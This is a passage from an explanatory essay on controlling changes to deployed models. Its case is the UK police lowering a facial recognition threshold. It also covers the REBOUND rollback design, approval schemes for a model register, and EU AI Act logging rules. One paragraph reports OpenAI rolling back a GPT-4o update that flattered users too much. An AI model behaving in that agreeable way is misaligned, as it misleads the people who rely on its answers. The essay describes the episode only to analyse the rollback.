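Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time. Nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a wrong match. DIGIT reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design".

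Human review has since proved less dependable than the Home Office suggested. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectorate's report of November 2026. Some investigators didn't know that the results weren't evidence, and some acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers acted inappropriately because they relied on the results. These findings weaken the case for a low threshold, which depends on officers reliably weeding out wrong matches.

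### What a threshold check would have changed

Each search could have come with proof of its software version and threshold, which a verifier would have checked against a register controlled by the council. While the higher threshold was in force, this check would have stopped a force or a technician from quietly searching at the old one. After the council reversed its order, every search at the lower threshold would have passed, and a force that kept the higher, less biased threshold would have failed. The check would not have made the software less biased or made it harder for the council to reverse its order.

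The version would also have passed, because the database was still running the approved version, although that version was out of date. The database uses version 5.5 of the software, released in 2020, while Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* gives 5.9 as the current version.

The Home Office has tested a replacement algorithm, which its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says forces can adopt from 2027. It will need a new threshold, because scores from different algorithms aren't comparable. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes tests of an Idemia algorithm at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, a scale on which an old entry of "0.80" would be meaningless.

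A public register would have made more difference than the check, because it would have shown both changes in 2024, and the data protection regulator and everyone else could have objected more than a year earlier.

A rule limiting what the council could register might have prevented the reversal. If the rule had capped wrong matches at 1% for every group, a threshold of 0.90 would have met it in the laboratory's tests. Even 0.85 would have narrowly failed, because its wrong-match rate for Black women was 1.2%. The council could then have restored the old threshold only by getting the rule changed, and whoever was responsible for the rule would have had to defend the change.

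The government now plans an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if it breaks the rules. It also plans to require independent tests for bias. In its announcement, the government doesn't say who would approve a change of threshold.

### When the older version is safer

A register that allowed only stricter thresholds and newer models would have stopped both the police chiefs' reversal and OpenAI's withdrawal of its overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the older, safer version, which took about 24 hours.

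If the register had covered the system prompt as well as the weights, OpenAI would have needed two approvals in two days, the first on a Sunday night.

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, propose a way to permit such rollbacks without permitting all rollbacks. Their system, REBOUND, protects cloud applications that run in trusted execution environments. They consider two attackers. An external attacker controls the storage and the virtual machine management software, and so can supply old files or crash the program at a chosen moment. An internal attacker is an administrator or client who is allowed to issue commands, including rollbacks. The application's users and auditors must trust the hardware and the reference monitor, a service that handles every change.

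REBOUND treats a return to an old version as a new forward step, for example when release 9 of a model is faulty and an administrator wants to restore release 8.

1. The administrator gives a reason, and the monitor logs the request.
2. The monitor checks that the request has the required approvals and that nobody has withdrawn release 8.
3. It checks release 8's hash against its current records.
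4. It adds a release 10 with the same hash as release 8 and a pointer back to it. Releases 8 and 9 stay in the records.
5. It logs the result, seals the records together with the next number of a monotonic counter, and then advances the counter.

The seal covers a single value

R = H(H_V ‖ H_S ‖ H_L)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins values. H_V summarises the catalogue of versions, H_S the snapshots, which are saved sets of versions that belong together, and H_L the log. If the list of snapshots had its own separate seal, an attacker could show the administrator last year's list with last year's valid seal, and so trick them into restoring a release with a known flaw. With REBOUND, the old list doesn't match the current R.

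A snapshot can include configuration files, so restoring an old model can also restore the threshold chosen for it.

Burke and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide who must approve a rollback. Their monitor enforces the organisation's policy, but they don't say what a good policy would be, and the reviewers who accepted the paper noted this as a concern. An authorised insider can therefore still return to any release that nobody has withdrawn. They can't hide the rollback, because the log is append-only and an auditor can check it against the sealed value. However, storing authenticated identities in the log is optional, and an organisation that leaves them out may learn what happened without being able to prove who did it.

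REBOUND marks a numbered version as withdrawn, but its steps for an ordinary update don't compare the new files with withdrawn ones. An insider might therefore resubmit a withdrawn model as if it were new. An auditor who traced the model's history would see the same hash twice, but only afterwards. A registrar using this design should block the hash as well as the version number.

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on real deployment software with three programs, from a ten-line example to the SQLite database. A rollback took about 20 seconds, and REBOUND accounted for less than one second of that. Deploying a new version of SQLite took 230 seconds with REBOUND and 220 without it. The work grows with the number of files and the length of the history. After 100 releases of 25 files each, an operation took 0.5 to 1 second per file, so a 25-file release would need roughly 12 to 25 seconds.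 Nimble updates an object in 30 to 40 milliseconds, but it doesn't support authorised rollback. REBOUND's delay would be a problem for a busy database, but not for a model register that changes a few times a month.

### Who should approve a change

Each way of controlling the register works differently against outsiders, insiders and the operator itself.

| Control of the register | Outsider | Insider | Operator | Emergency |
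|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | Blocks them unless they steal the signing key | Blocks only those who can't write to the register | Doesn't block it | The operator can act at once |
| Separate registrar | Blocks them unless they also break into the registrar | Blocks the operator's staff, but not the registrar's | Blocks it unless the registrar agrees | The registrar needs someone on call |
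| Two of three approvers | Blocks them even if they steal one key | Blocks anyone acting alone | Blocks it only if at least two approvers are independent of it | Two people have to respond |
| Public log | Exposes a change later | Exposes a change later | Exposes a change later, and may deter it | No delay |
| Approvals that expire | Limits how long an old approval works | Limits how long an old approval works | Limits how long an old approval works, unless it can renew the approval itself | A bad approval ends by itself, but the system may stop if nobody renews a good one |

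The British arrangement was close to the first row. The council that set the threshold represents the forces that use the software, so people who wanted more leads could go directly to those who could change the threshold. A separate registrar, one that didn't depend on the operator for money or appointments, could have refused the same request or asked for evidence that the missing leads were correct, though it could also have agreed.

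If all three approvers work for the operator, a two-of-three approval rule stops a rogue employee but not a decision by management. An independent third approver is the hardest of the three to reach outside working hours.

A log and an expiry date are more useful alongside an approval rule than in place of one. In an emergency, one independent approver could authorise a change for 48 hours, with the change recorded publicly at once and a second approval required to extend it. OpenAI could have restored the older GPT-4o under this rule and justified it later in the week. But someone who stole that approver's key could also make a change that lasted 48 hours. The registrar could reduce this risk by allowing emergency changes only to a short list of fallback versions, each with its own tested threshold.

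Changes that make a system stricter also need approval, because a higher threshold can make police miss real suspects or help a lender turn people away.

### The EU AI Act

The law could settle some of this. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets rules for high-risk systems, which include many used for lending, hiring and biometric identification. The UK is outside the EU, so the Act doesn't govern the British police. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

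Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to log events automatically throughout its life, partly so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the log must at least include

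- when each use started and ended,
- the database that the system searched,
- the input that led to a match, and
- the people who verified the result.

This list doesn't include the model hash or the threshold. A log that met only this minimum could show that matches had become more frequent, but not whether someone had lowered the threshold.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, and a deployer that makes one takes on the provider's duties.

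Whether lowering the threshold counts as a substantial modification therefore depends partly on what the provider wrote down beforehand. If its assessment covered thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90, an operator could probably go from 0.90 to 0.70 without a new assessment, even though wrong matches in the British tests rose from zero to 32.6% over that range. The Act has no separate rule on rollback, so the same definition applies to a return to an earlier version.

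The provider's technical documentation must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier ones. Article 15 also requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter how a system behaves. A hash or threshold check could help a provider meet that duty, but the Act doesn't require either, and an operator that changes its own threshold isn't an unauthorised third party.
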